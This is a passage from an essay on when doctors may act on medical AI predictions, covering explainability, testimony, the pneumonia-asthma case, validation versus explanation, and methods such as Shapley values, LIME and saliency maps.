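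They apply the definition to a model that Song and colleagues built for patients at a military hospital in Beijing who had disorders of consciousness after a brain injury. The model predicts whether a patient will recover consciousness within twelve months. It was 88% accurate on patients outside the training data, including some at a hospital in Guangzhou. It correctly predicted the recovery of seven of eight patients whom doctors had scored so low for signs of consciousness that their families could legally have withdrawn life support.

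The model is linear, meaning it multiplies each of its nine inputs by a fixed number and adds up the results. Three of the inputs are the patient's age, the cause of the injury and how long the condition has lasted. The other six come from a brain scan and measure activity in known areas or the connections between them. Song and colleagues called the model interpretable, and by most standards it is.

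Nyrup and Robinson agree that the model is highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to do further research, because they can compare each input with earlier studies. It is less explainable to a physician deciding whether to use it in a hospital with different patients. One of the most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a group of brain areas that is most active at rest. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and experience of meditation can all affect this activity. Nobody knows whether they still affect it after a severe brain injury, so the physician cannot tell whether the predictions will hold for the new patients.

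A physician at the bedside also has to combine the model's score with other test results. Suppose that a blood test for some enzyme also predicts recovery. One patient gets a high score of 18 from the model but tests negative for the enzyme, and another gets 13 and tests positive. Which patient should have priority for treatment depends partly on how much the two tests overlap. If the brain activity that the model measures also produces the enzyme, the results partly repeat each other, as in the second row of the table, but they are better evidence together if a separate process produces it. Researchers could measure the overlap directly, but not for every combination of tests, so physicians have to estimate it from what they know of the biology.

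In both cases the physician can see exactly how the model works but lacks knowledge about the brain. Publishing the model's formula or replacing a complicated model with a simple one would not supply that knowledge.

Nyrup and Robinson admit that the definition is permissive. If the only purpose were to help relatives tell a coherent story about a patient's coma, and the relatives believed in astrology, the position of the stars would count as a good explanation. They reply that people almost always want the story to be true too, and that anyone who disagrees about the purpose should say so. This reply seems adequate for doctors, whose purposes nearly always require accurate predictions. But under this definition, a developer who calls a model "explainable" tells us very little without specifying to whom and for what purpose.

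### The testimony of an expert

Doctors also believe many things because a colleague told them. In a passage reproduced in *Inferring and Explaining*, Gilbert Harman analysed accepting eyewitness testimony as two inferences to the best explanation. We first infer that the witness says something because he believes it, not because he has something to gain. We then infer that he believes it because he saw it happen, not because he hallucinated. Lipton (1998) put the idea more generally in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, saying that we accept what an informant says if its truth is part of the best explanation of why the informant said it.

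A model that returns a score has no beliefs or motives, so Harman's first inference does not apply. Lipton observed that informants can mislead us through dishonesty or honest incompetence. Such a model can mislead only through incompetence, although the company selling it may exaggerate its accuracy. The doctor should therefore ask what best explains the high score. The man may have tuberculosis, which caused a shadow of a kind the model has learned to recognise, or the model may have relied on a shortcut, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner.

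A good record makes the first answer more plausible, but a model that relies on a shortcut can also have a good record. If the developers tested the model at the hospitals that supplied its training data, the choice of scanner would have predicted tuberculosis in those tests too. It may not predict tuberculosis at a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

Lipton's contrastive questions can help here. Suppose the man's X-ray came from the suspect scanner. A hospital, though rarely a single doctor, can compare his score with those of other patients imaged on it. If most of them get low scores, the scanner cannot by itself explain why this man got a high score and they did not. If nearly all of them get high scores, the scanner explains his score at least as well as tuberculosis does, and the score gives the doctor little reason to believe that he has the disease.

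Nobody reasons like this every time someone tells them something. When a ticket-seller told Lipton that a return to Sheffield cost thirty-six pounds, he just believed her, but he would not have believed thirty-six thousand. He suggested that we accept testimony by default unless something makes us look closer, such as a conflict with what we already believe.

Doctors may not always examine a model's output closely when they should. Hussain, Lam and Acosta-Perez (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave 32 physicians the results of randomised trials together with a model's predictions for individual patients. When the two conflicted, most physicians moved towards the treatment supported by the model's predictions, often before reading anything about how the model had been trained or validated. After reading about the validation, they rated the model as more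 reliable, but most could not describe how it had been validated. A conflict with trial evidence should prompt doctors to examine the model more closely, although moving towards its prediction was not necessarily wrong, since trials report averages and an individual patient may differ from the average.

Some philosophers think that people need less reason than this to accept testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes them as anti-reductionists who compare testimony to perception or memory. One of their arguments, which Lipton attributes to Tony Coady, is that people could not share a language unless most of what they told each other was true. This argument gives doctors no reason to trust a model's tuberculosis score, because a badly trained model could be wrong most of the time without affecting our language.

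A doctor should not simply adopt the output of a more reliable model if the doctor has evidence the model lacked. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) describes a view called AI preemptionism, on which the output of a recognised artificial authority replaces the user's own reasons. The argument is that users who mix in their own evidence will tend to make the result less accurate. That is right if the model has already used everything the doctor knows and used it better, because the doctor would then be counting the same evidence twice. But if the model was given only the X-ray of the man with the cough, a doctor who adopted a low score would be ignoring the ten kilograms he has lost.

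Lipton notes that agreement between experts usually counts in favour of what they say, but can also be a sign that they share an unreliable source. Two tuberculosis models trained on the same hospital's X-rays may agree because they learned the same shortcut, so a high score from the second might add almost no evidence for the diagnosis.

### A clinical explanation

The score is for a disease that would explain the man's cough, but the doctor has to supply the explanation. Some systems can do more than give a score. Bodlović and colleagues describe step by step how a doctor might question a diagnostic program about the woman with dark urine.

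The doctor first asks why the woman has these symptoms, and the program gives the diagnosis, haemolytic anaemia with an infection. When the doctor asks why it is not leukaemia, the program returns anaemia as the best explanation. The doctor then asks what makes it the best, and the program lists the absence of blasts and the presence of the panagglutinin.

Once the doctor brings up leukaemia, the conversation shifts from using the diagnosis to explain the symptoms to using the symptoms to justify the diagnosis. Bodlović and colleagues conclude that doctors typically want justification more than understanding. One of their reasons is that, according to some philosophers, people can understand something through a false theory. A doctor could understand very well how leukaemia would cause dark urine, but that would not help a woman with dark urine who does not have leukaemia.

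Nyrup and Robinson report a case that supports the claim. When Sendak and colleagues introduced a model for detecting sepsis, the clinicians were not interested in having it interpret the cause, because the treatment would be the same regardless. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant for, all of which bear on whether to believe its output.

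But it is hard to justify a diagnosis without understanding it. To rule out leukaemia, the doctor has to know what leukaemia would do to the woman's blood. Bodlović and colleagues accept that this is a kind of understanding, but regard it as secondary. Treating it as secondary seems fair while the doctor is choosing between two diseases, but less so afterwards. If the woman's cough clears up but her urine stays dark, the doctor has to understand which disease caused which symptom to suspect that the anaemia is still active. Knowing only that the diagnosis was well supported would not help the doctor interpret the change.

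As a further complication, Bodlović and colleagues describe a program that gives the right diagnosis and good reasons for this woman, but would be wrong about any other set of symptoms. It was right by luck, so in one sense its diagnosis is unjustified. They suggest that the doctor might not care, since she is treating only this patient. Whether she should care depends on what she can check. If the program points to the panagglutinin, she can read the laboratory report and judge the argument herself, however bad the program is with other patients. If it gives only a diagnosis, she must rely mostly on its record with other patients, so the luck matters a great deal.

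The main advantage of an explanation over testimony is that the doctor can assess it without trusting its source, if she knows how each disease would produce the findings. Bodlović and colleagues conclude that the doctor's goal is the truth about this patient, and that she should seek either justification or understanding, whichever better serves that goal. This view is more defensible than a general preference for justification.

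### Supporting reasoning instead of delivering decisions

Hospitals usually call programs of this kind "clinical decision support systems". In *From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems*, van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef (2021) argue that they should be called "reasoning support" instead, because a clinician has to combine many kinds of information into a coherent "picture of the patient" and answer for the conclusions drawn from it. A program can contribute statistics and find patterns in complex data, but the clinician has to interpret the results and fit them to the patient. The program should therefore show which factors led to its advice, so that the clinician can judge whether they are medically plausible and apply to this person. Health Education England repeats the suggestion about the name in *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, because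 the clinician keeps the final responsibility.

In the case of the man with the cough, a list of factors could be very useful. The doctor would know to discount the score if the list included the type of scanner, and not to count the weight loss again if it was already there. But plausibility is an imperfect test, because an unfamiliar factor may be a real discovery and a familiar one may have had little effect on the output. Nyrup and Robinson think that clinics, unlike research laboratories, should favour accepted knowledge when they have to choose. This policy will sometimes lead doctors to ignore a good prediction, but it is probably safer when a patient's health depends on the decision.

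Sokol and colleagues go further and object to any ready-made conclusion, which they say competes with the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it. They also complain that many models look at a patient's state at a single moment and ignore how it is changing. Such a model gives the same prediction for two patients with identical readings on Tuesday, even if one is nearly ready to go home and the other will need intensive care by Thursday.

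Sokol and colleagues would rather have programs that help doctors think. A program could show how a patient's likely progress depends on whether a missing test result is positive or negative. It could prompt the doctor to look for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, or to start from how common the disease is and revise the probability with each finding. These are sensible remedies for premature closure and for neglecting how rare a disease is. But they propose such programs without testing them, and doctors under pressure may find a series of prompts more burdensome than a single answer.

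A ready-made conclusion can sometimes improve a doctor's reasoning, as when a language model names a disease the doctor had forgotten. Sokol and colleagues themselves allow programs to take over well-defined tasks in stable conditions. Reading one X-ray may be such a task, but weighing it against the rest of the man's history is not. A program could read the X-ray and leave the weighing to the doctor, as long as its output showed what information it had used. If a note beside the tuberculosis score stated that the model had only the X-ray, the doctor would know that the score didn't account for the man's ten-kilogram weight loss.

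## Acting on a prediction nobody can explain

Suppose the hospital adds that note and also measures the model's likelihood ratio among its own patients. The doctor then knows what information went into the tuberculosis score and how much the score should count, but nobody knows what in the man's X-ray produced a high score. Some writers think she should not act on the score until somebody can explain it to her, and others think that making this a general rule would lead to more deaths. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time towards either side.

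### The argument for requiring an explanation

People put the case for an explanation in different ways, but it usually comes to something like this:

1. A doctor may act on a claim about a patient only if she has good reason to believe it.
2. She has good reason to believe it only if she understands why it is so.
3. Nobody understands why an opaque model gives the outputs it does.
4. Therefore, a doctor may not act on the output of an opaque model.

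The conclusion seems to follow only because the subject changes between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 sounds right when it is about the patient. A doctor who believes a man has tuberculosis should have a clinical explanation, meaning some idea of how the disease would produce his cough and fever. Step 3 is about the software, and nobody has a model explanation for that. If both steps are about the patient, step 3 is false, since a doctor can often explain an illness without knowing anything about the model. If both are about the model, step 2 is doubtful, since doctors rightly rely on MRI scanners they could not explain.

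*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) defends a version of the argument that concerns the model. It holds that clinicians need sufficient reason to regard an AI system as trustworthy, and that opacity directly undermines that reason. Opacity removes one kind of reason, but a long record of correct answers is another, and an opaque model can have such a record. The argument's defenders therefore need to show that doctors who lack an explanation will treat their patients worse, and they have some good grounds for thinking so.

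One argument for explanations is that they help doctors detect errors. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that opacity prevents clinicians from testing a system's outputs against their own knowledge and experience. A doctor would ignore a tuberculosis score if she knew that it came from a mark in the corner of the X-ray. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a clinician, Hanne, who tried out a system for predicting cerebral palsy in infants. The system gave one infant a risk of 1%, which agreed with the clinicians' own conclusion, but Hanne looked troubled. The developers later added a graph of the prediction for each five-second window, so that she could judge the flagged snippets herself. Hanne said that this allowed her to decide in each case whether to trust the prediction. Her earlier unease was understandable, because a number alone would have given her nothing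 to examine if the system had disagreed with her, but it is not evidence that the prediction was unreliable.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) replies that users should ideally know in which kinds of cases a tool is more likely to be wrong, and that finding this out requires measuring the tool's performance, not explaining it. That is right for the kinds of error somebody has thought to count, but Hanne's graph might also have revealed a kind nobody had thought of.

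Doctors also need explanations to choose an intervention. Alex John London, a philosopher who rejects the general argument, gives an example that supports this part of it. A model of hospital readmissions gave patients a higher risk if their records contained a negative cocaine test. Someone who knows this has at least part of a model explanation, but still does not know why these patients come back or how to keep them out of hospital. The need to choose an intervention is therefore a reason to demand clinical explanations, which publishing the workings of the model would not provide.

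Finally, an explanation can help a doctor recognise patients unlike those the model was trained on. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, borrow the example of a model that has learned to recognise Covid-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. The virus mutates, and a few years later fewer patients have those symptoms. Doctors could foresee that the model would start to miss cases, but only if they knew which symptoms it used.

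### The pneumonia model

The most famous example in this debate is a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate a pneumonia patient's probability of dying. A hospital could use such estimates to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Verma and Gill (2021) report that on one dataset a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler linear model, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On another dataset, the network's lead was only about 0.02. Although the network scored higher on both, the researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

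They had been warned off by a third kind of model, which learned rules that people could read. One of them was

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x),

meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. As Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains, doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than everyone else.

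Some invented figures show how dangerous the rule could have been. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die if they were sent home, but intensive care reduces this to 5%, and the hospital gives it to all of them. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly learn that

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%,

which is half the risk of the other patients. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, the patients with asthma will be among the first to go. But the probability that matters to them is now

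P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%,

and nobody in the records was in that position. Testing the model on further patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because those patients also received the usual care.

Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, thinks the case shows that hospitals need models people can read. If the rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, the neural network probably had too, and using it for admissions could have harmed people with asthma. Even if the researchers had corrected the network for asthma, it might have learned other harmful patterns that the rule-based model had missed. This fear was reasonable, because a newer readable model later showed that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of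 a talk by Caruana. The newer model was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can inspect and edit each one. Caruana reports that these models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems.

London, by contrast, argues that the model correctly predicted what its data recorded, the risk of dying under standard medical care. An insurer could have used it safely, and so could a hospital looking for patients who needed more than the usual care. It was misleading only when someone took it to show how much danger patients would be in without treatment. London adds that this reading would be wrong for many patients, not just those with asthma, because everyone's outcome depends partly on treatment. With detailed records of who received which treatment, even a simple model would show that asthma is dangerous without intensive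 care. He recommends finding out which decisions the data can support, testing the model on those decisions, and using it only for those.

Ratti and Zuchowski side with London. They distinguish what a system does (here, classify patients as high or low risk) from what people want it to achieve (direct care to those who need it most). If the developers had recorded that the data reflected aggressive treatment of asthma, they could have seen that the classifications would not achieve that purpose. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) accepts part of this reading, calling the original model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

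London seems to have identified the fault correctly. Developers can ask whether treatment affected the outcomes a model learned from without reading the model's rules, and they should ask this about every model trained on treated patients. But Caruana describes the readable rules as the key to discovering the problem with asthma, and a developer can forget to ask the question or ask it without thinking of asthma. It is safer to ask the question and also use a readable model, though readable models do not reveal everything either. The newer model revealed problems with chest pain and heart disease that the researchers had not found in the earlier rules.

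### Aspirin, lithium and "lethal prejudice"

London's wider reply, published in 2019, is that doctors have always acted without explanations. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and how it does so is still uncertain. Experienced doctors often cannot explain their own judgements about how age or other illnesses will affect a treatment.

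He also describes treatments that did harm despite having a good explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

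London concludes that when we know little about causes, testing whether something works is more important than explaining why. A less accurate model will miss more disease or send more healthy people for needless tests. Suppose an opaque model detects 90% of 2,000 patients with a disease, and a readable model detects 85% with the same number of false alarms. The readable model would miss 100 more patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*).

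London's cases count strongly against the claim that doctors must know the mechanism of whatever they use. They do less to show that doctors can manage without any causal knowledge. A randomised trial of lithium can establish that it causes patients to improve, even if nobody knows how. A test of a model's accuracy establishes only that high scores go with a certain disease or outcome. Acting on the scores may still not help anyone, as the pneumonia model shows. London accepts this, and says that how to improve patients' outcomes is a separate causal question, which doctors can't expect to answer with such a model.

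### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use a theory called computational reliabilism to explain when doctors are justified in believing the outputs of a model they don't understand. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, whether or not she can follow the process. In their example, an imaginary program calculates doses of chemotherapy, and the doctor may trust a particular dose because the program gives trustworthy results most of the time.

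Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable. Its developers have checked it against known solutions and experimental data. Its results do not depend on arbitrary features of how they built it. There is a history of success or failure with such programs. Experts in the field have judged the results. Transparency can be further evidence, but Durán and Jongsma think it is not enough. To make an opaque model A transparent, developers usually write a second program, P, whose output people can read. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly, and if P is opaque too, she is no better off than before. This is a serious problem for explanations that come from a second program, but much less so for rules or weights that people can read directly.

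*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) finds the theory promising but too vague. Durán and Jongsma's formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that was right by luck. A model slightly better than a very bad one could meet that standard. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) requires a reliable algorithm to produce true outputs most of the time. This is still too weak for medicine, because if 1% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time while missing every patient who has it.

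Durán does not think a good score is enough, however. He discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on the measure used for the pneumonia models, and fell to the level of guessing when its developers assigned the labels at random, as it should have. Durán still denies that facial features can justify believing that someone is a criminal. This seems right, but it relies on some of the understanding that reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary. We distrust the network because we know something about crime and faces, even if we know nothing about how the network works. A doctor can likewise use what she knows about tuberculosis to judge whether an X-ray could reveal it.

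Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a prediction from acting on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors will give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others will wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop an infection. Both groups can believe the prediction, but they have different treatment thresholds because they weigh the harm of needless treatment against the harm of delay differently. A full explanation of the model would not settle that disagreement.

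### Explanation or validation

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, states the two sides of the debate as rival conditions:

- **Explanation View:** a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output only if somebody offers her an explanation, produced after the fact, that enables her to understand why the model gave it.
- **Validation View:** a clinician is justified in using the output if the model has passed the tests of safety and reliability that drugs and medical devices have to pass.

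The Explanation View and the Validation View conflict over models that have passed the tests but come without explanations. Under the Explanation View, a doctor isn't justified in acting on such a model's predictions, because an explanation is necessary. Under the Validation View, the doctor is justified, because passing the tests is sufficient. Holm defends the Explanation View, but only for decisions that doctor and patient make together. He allows that in other cases a doctor may be justified in deferring to a model solely because it is accurate.

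His main example comes from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque model ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. The doctor can tell the woman about the side effects and that the model is very accurate, but she can't explain why removing both breasts is likely to turn out better than the alternatives. Holm thinks the woman needs to know this before she can decide.

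Holm is right that something important is missing, but it seems to be information about what each operation would do for someone like this woman, rather than an explanation of the model. She would not be much better informed if she learned that the model had given a lot of weight to her age and the size of the tumour. Her doctor could tell her what to expect from each operation without understanding the model if a good trial had compared them in similar patients, but if nobody had compared them, even a perfect explanation of the model would not help the doctor answer. The example therefore gives us a reason to demand evidence about the treatments, but only a weak reason to demand an explanation of the output.

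### When a less accurate model may do more good

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard think that London is too quick to infer that an accurate model will improve patients' health. A model helps patients only through what doctors do with it, and doctors often ignore algorithms. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is more common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

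This could reverse London's calculation. If doctors act on 70% of the opaque model's correct warnings but 90% of the readable model's, then in the example of 2,000 patients they would treat 1,260 of the 1,800 that the opaque model detects, and 1,530 of the 1,700 that the readable model detects. These percentages are invented, and we would also need to know how often doctors act on false alarms. But the more accurate model doesn't necessarily help more people, and Hatherley and colleagues suggest that a preference for accurate opaque models could also be a lethal prejudice.

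London has a partial answer, because he wants hospitals to test models against standard care before using them, in trials that measure patient outcomes. If doctors ignored an opaque model, such a trial would show little benefit, and London would have no reason to prefer the model. Hatherley and colleagues reject only a blanket preference for accuracy, and expect that opaque models may eventually be safe enough to use. The two sides disagree mostly about which model to choose before anyone has run such a trial.

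Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors' preference for readable models gives developers a reason to build them, even if the preference is a prejudice. This is sensible advice for a company that wants doctors to use its product soon, but it is less convincing as a long-term policy, since training might change doctors' minds. They also point out that some doctors care less about accuracy than London assumes. In one study, some pathologists only wanted a model to flag suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves.

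All this depends on readable models being less accurate, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies. According to Hatherley and colleagues, she argues that simple models can be as accurate as neural networks when the data consist of naturally meaningful features, as medical records often do. Developers who understand a model's results can also improve the data for the next version, and may end up with a more accurate model.

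Blackman and Veerapen think that mathematics rules out any advantage for readable models as a class. Let M be the set of all possible models for a task and E the explainable ones among them. Since E is part of M,

max accuracy in E ≤ max accuracy in M.

The best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall, but developers cannot simply pick the best model. They pick the one that did best on the patients they have data about, and the more models they can choose from, the greater the risk of choosing one that fits the peculiarities of those data. Blackman and Veerapen reply that testing on data kept out of training guards against this. It does if the peculiarities differ between the training and test data, but it would not have helped with the pneumonia model, because the hospitals had treated asthma aggressively in both. Developers have to find out for each task how much accuracy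 they would lose by using an explainable model.

Grote thinks that interpretable models are the most promising approach, but he doesn't expect very simple ones to be enough. He calls regression models and short decision trees strongly interpretable, and doubts that they can match neural networks at tasks such as reading medical images. Moderately interpretable models combine a neural network with parts that people can follow. Barnett and colleagues built one that estimates whether a lump on a mammogram is cancerous. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, and the model learned typical examples from them. Training also penalised the model for relying on anything irrelevant. Given a new image, it highlights the regions it relies on and compares them with the typical examples.

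The radiologists scored 0.91 on the measure used for the pneumonia models, and the model scored about 0.07 lower. Grote acknowledges that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done on the same images, or whether the highlighted regions help radiologists avoid mistakes. If he had to choose, he would still prefer a model that we understand reasonably well and that is stable across settings to one that performs extremely well in some conditions but can fail badly in others. Almost anyone would share that preference, but it assumes that the readable model is stable, and the only way to find out is to test it in other hospitals.

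### How far a model is like a drug

London's argument depends on treating models like drugs, and Grote's main objection is that a drug's effects are more likely to hold in new settings. If a trial has included the relevant kinds of patients, doctors can often expect a drug to have a similar effect outside the trial. A model's accuracy may fall even at another hospital in the same city, because that hospital may have different patients or cameras, or may label its data differently. Statisticians call such changes distribution shifts. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, which had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. When Beede and colleagues studied its use in Thailand, in work published in 2020, poor lighting had made many photographs too bad for it to grade.

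The difference arises because a drug acts on the patient's body, which is much the same from place to place, whereas a model acts on data that also depend on how the hospital recorded them. DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that many models for detecting Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on features such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a model could fail at a hospital that marks its X-rays or positions its patients differently.

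Blackman and Veerapen reply that a poor result in a new hospital is a fault in the model or its training data. Developers can reveal such faults by being open about how they built and tested the model. They add that a model can give a sensible explanation and still be wrong. The Thai case supports them, since people noticed the bad lighting by trying the model in a few clinics, without needing to understand the model.

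In another exchange in their review, a critic of the comparison argues that doctors at least know what they are considering when they prescribe lithium. For example, they can decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnicity was very rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can compare a patient with a model's training data in the same way. They can, but the lack of an explanation weakens the analogy most here, because doctors may not know which differences matter. The kidneys remove lithium from the body, so a doctor knows to be careful with a patient whose kidneys are failing, even though nobody is sure how lithium affects mood. With an opaque model, the difference that matters could be the patient's age, the brand of scanner or the angle of a shoulder.

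Ratti and Zuchowski try to save the analogy by looking more closely at how researchers develop drugs. A trial shows only that a molecule works at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, for certain patients and by a certain measure. Drug developers collect this information so that doctors can tell when a new patient is similar enough to those in the trial. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to collect the equivalent for models, including who should use them, what equipment and data they need, how well they perform for different groups of patients, and which decisions they are meant for. They distinguish a model's reliability in its original setting from its reliability in a new one. The information can support both, but the second only if the new setting is similar to the original.

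One of their own examples suggests that such documentation sometimes has to include a look inside the model. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported that they could distinguish tumours from normal tissue by traces of microbes, with 95% to 100% accuracy across 32 types of cancer. Three years later, Gihawi and colleagues showed that the result was invalid. Much of the supposedly microbial DNA was human DNA that earlier researchers had mislabelled. One warning sign was that some of the microbes the model used normally live in extreme environments and had never been found in people. A biologist could notice this only by seeing which microbes they were, because the accuracy figures alone would have looked excellent.

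The analogy with drugs therefore supports London's demand for testing, but models need more testing than drugs usually do. A hospital that adopts a model should test it on its own patients, and again when its equipment or patients change. Explanations can suggest what to check, and are most useful when a hospital cannot collect enough cases to test the model properly.

### When the cause changes the action

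The clinicians who used Sendak and colleagues' sepsis model did not want it to interpret the cause, because they would have given the same treatment regardless. We can state their reasoning more generally. Suppose that a prediction might be true because of any of the causes c₁, …, cₙ, and let U(a, cᵢ) be the expected benefit of action a if the cause is cᵢ. If some action a satisfies

U(a, cᵢ) ≥ U(b, cᵢ) for every cause cᵢ and every alternative b,

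then learning the cause cannot give the doctor a reason to do something else. A patient with suspected sepsis usually needs antibiotics and fluids quickly, whether the infection began in the lungs or the bladder. A day later, the condition may no longer hold. If the infection comes from an abscess, a surgeon may have to drain it, so the doctor then needs to know the cause.

The pneumonia model calls for another question, which is whether acting on the prediction would change the conditions that made it accurate. A low risk of death under intensive care is no reason to withhold intensive care. With these two questions, we can sort the decisions discussed so far:

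| Decision | Would a causal account change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start treating suspected sepsis | Usually not | The first treatment is much the same for every likely cause |
| Choose the next treatment for sepsis | Yes | Some sources of infection need surgery |
| Refer a patient with a suspicious retinal photograph | No | The specialist will examine the eye in any case |
| Estimate deaths from pneumonia under usual care | No | The estimate only has to be accurate, and the care to stay the same |
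| Decide which pneumonia patients to send home | Yes | A low risk may be due to treatment the patient would then lose |
| Choose between operations for breast cancer | Yes | The choice depends on what each operation would do |

The doctor still needs to find out whether the model is reliable in her hospital, even where the table has a "no". Where it has a "yes", she does not necessarily need to know every step of a mechanism, since a randomised trial can show which operation has better results without showing why.

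The doctor can isolate the man with the cough and test his sputum based on an unexplained score, because both are sensible precautions whatever in the X-ray produced the score. But she should have stronger evidence, such as bacteria grown from his sputum, before she starts him on months of tuberculosis drugs.

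## Checking heat maps, feature scores and other model explanations

Suppose the company behind the tuberculosis model adds a coloured overlay to each X-ray, and in the man's case it is brightest over the shadow in his lung. The overlay is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produced it after the model had given its score. Before the doctor lets it influence her, she needs to know what question it addresses and how faithful it is, meaning how well it reflects what produced the score. Other tools give a number for each of the patient's features, or describe a change that would have altered the score. These three kinds of explanation address different questions and are easy to confuse.

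### One small model, explained in several ways

An invented model shows the differences. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from two features only:

| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 10% | 20% |
| Low blood pressure | 30% | 60% |

A woman has both features, so her estimated risk is 60%. How much of that is due to the fever? Fever adds 10 points if we start from a patient with neither feature, but 30 points if the patient's blood pressure is already low. Shapley values settle the matter by averaging over the orders in which we could add the features:

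fever: (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points

low blood pressure: (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points.

The two values add up to 50 points, the gap between 10% and 60%. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the results of cooperation among the players. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates it with two friends splitting a taxi fare. Ten features can be added in more than three million orders, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the values. SHAP also normally starts from the model's average prediction, not from a patient who has none of the features.

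LIME, another popular tool, replaces the model with a simple formula that roughly matches it for patients similar to this one. Taking away only the woman's fever lowers her risk by 30 points, and taking away only her low blood pressure lowers it by 40. A formula that fits her and these two variants is

risk = 60 − 30 × (no fever) − 40 × (normal blood pressure),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. For a patient with neither feature, the formula gives a risk of −10%, which is impossible. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu compare this kind of approximation to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and cannot follow it everywhere.

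A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Suppose the hospital's software raises an alarm whenever the risk is above 25%. If the woman's blood pressure had been normal, her risk would have been 20% and there would have been no alarm. Without the fever, her risk would still have been 30%, so the software would still have raised the alarm.

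We can also look for a minimal sufficient set, a smallest group of features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Low blood pressure alone guarantees the alarm, so the set does not include fever, even though fever has a Shapley value of 20 points. The two results are consistent because Shapley values divide up the percentage, while the sufficient set concerns the alarm. Computer scientists call such sets "abductive explanations". The name is misleading here because finding one involves no hypothesis about why the patient is ill.

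The table of four percentages is an interpretable model, because a doctor can read the answer to any of these questions from it without a second program. With ten yes-or-no features, the table would need 1,024 entries, so developers use more compact forms, such as short decision trees or formulas that add up a contribution from each feature. Such a formula would need an extra term for the combination of the two features to reproduce even this small table, because fever adds 10 percentage points in one row and 30 in the other.

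For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts that most influenced the output. Some methods estimate how much the output would change if a given pixel were slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, which is very common in medical imaging, uses coarser regions that the network has identified. Cynthia Rudin objects that these maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking", as Hatherley and colleagues report. The doctor cannot learn from a map over the man's lung which feature of the shadow raised the score.

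### Which contrasts these methods explain

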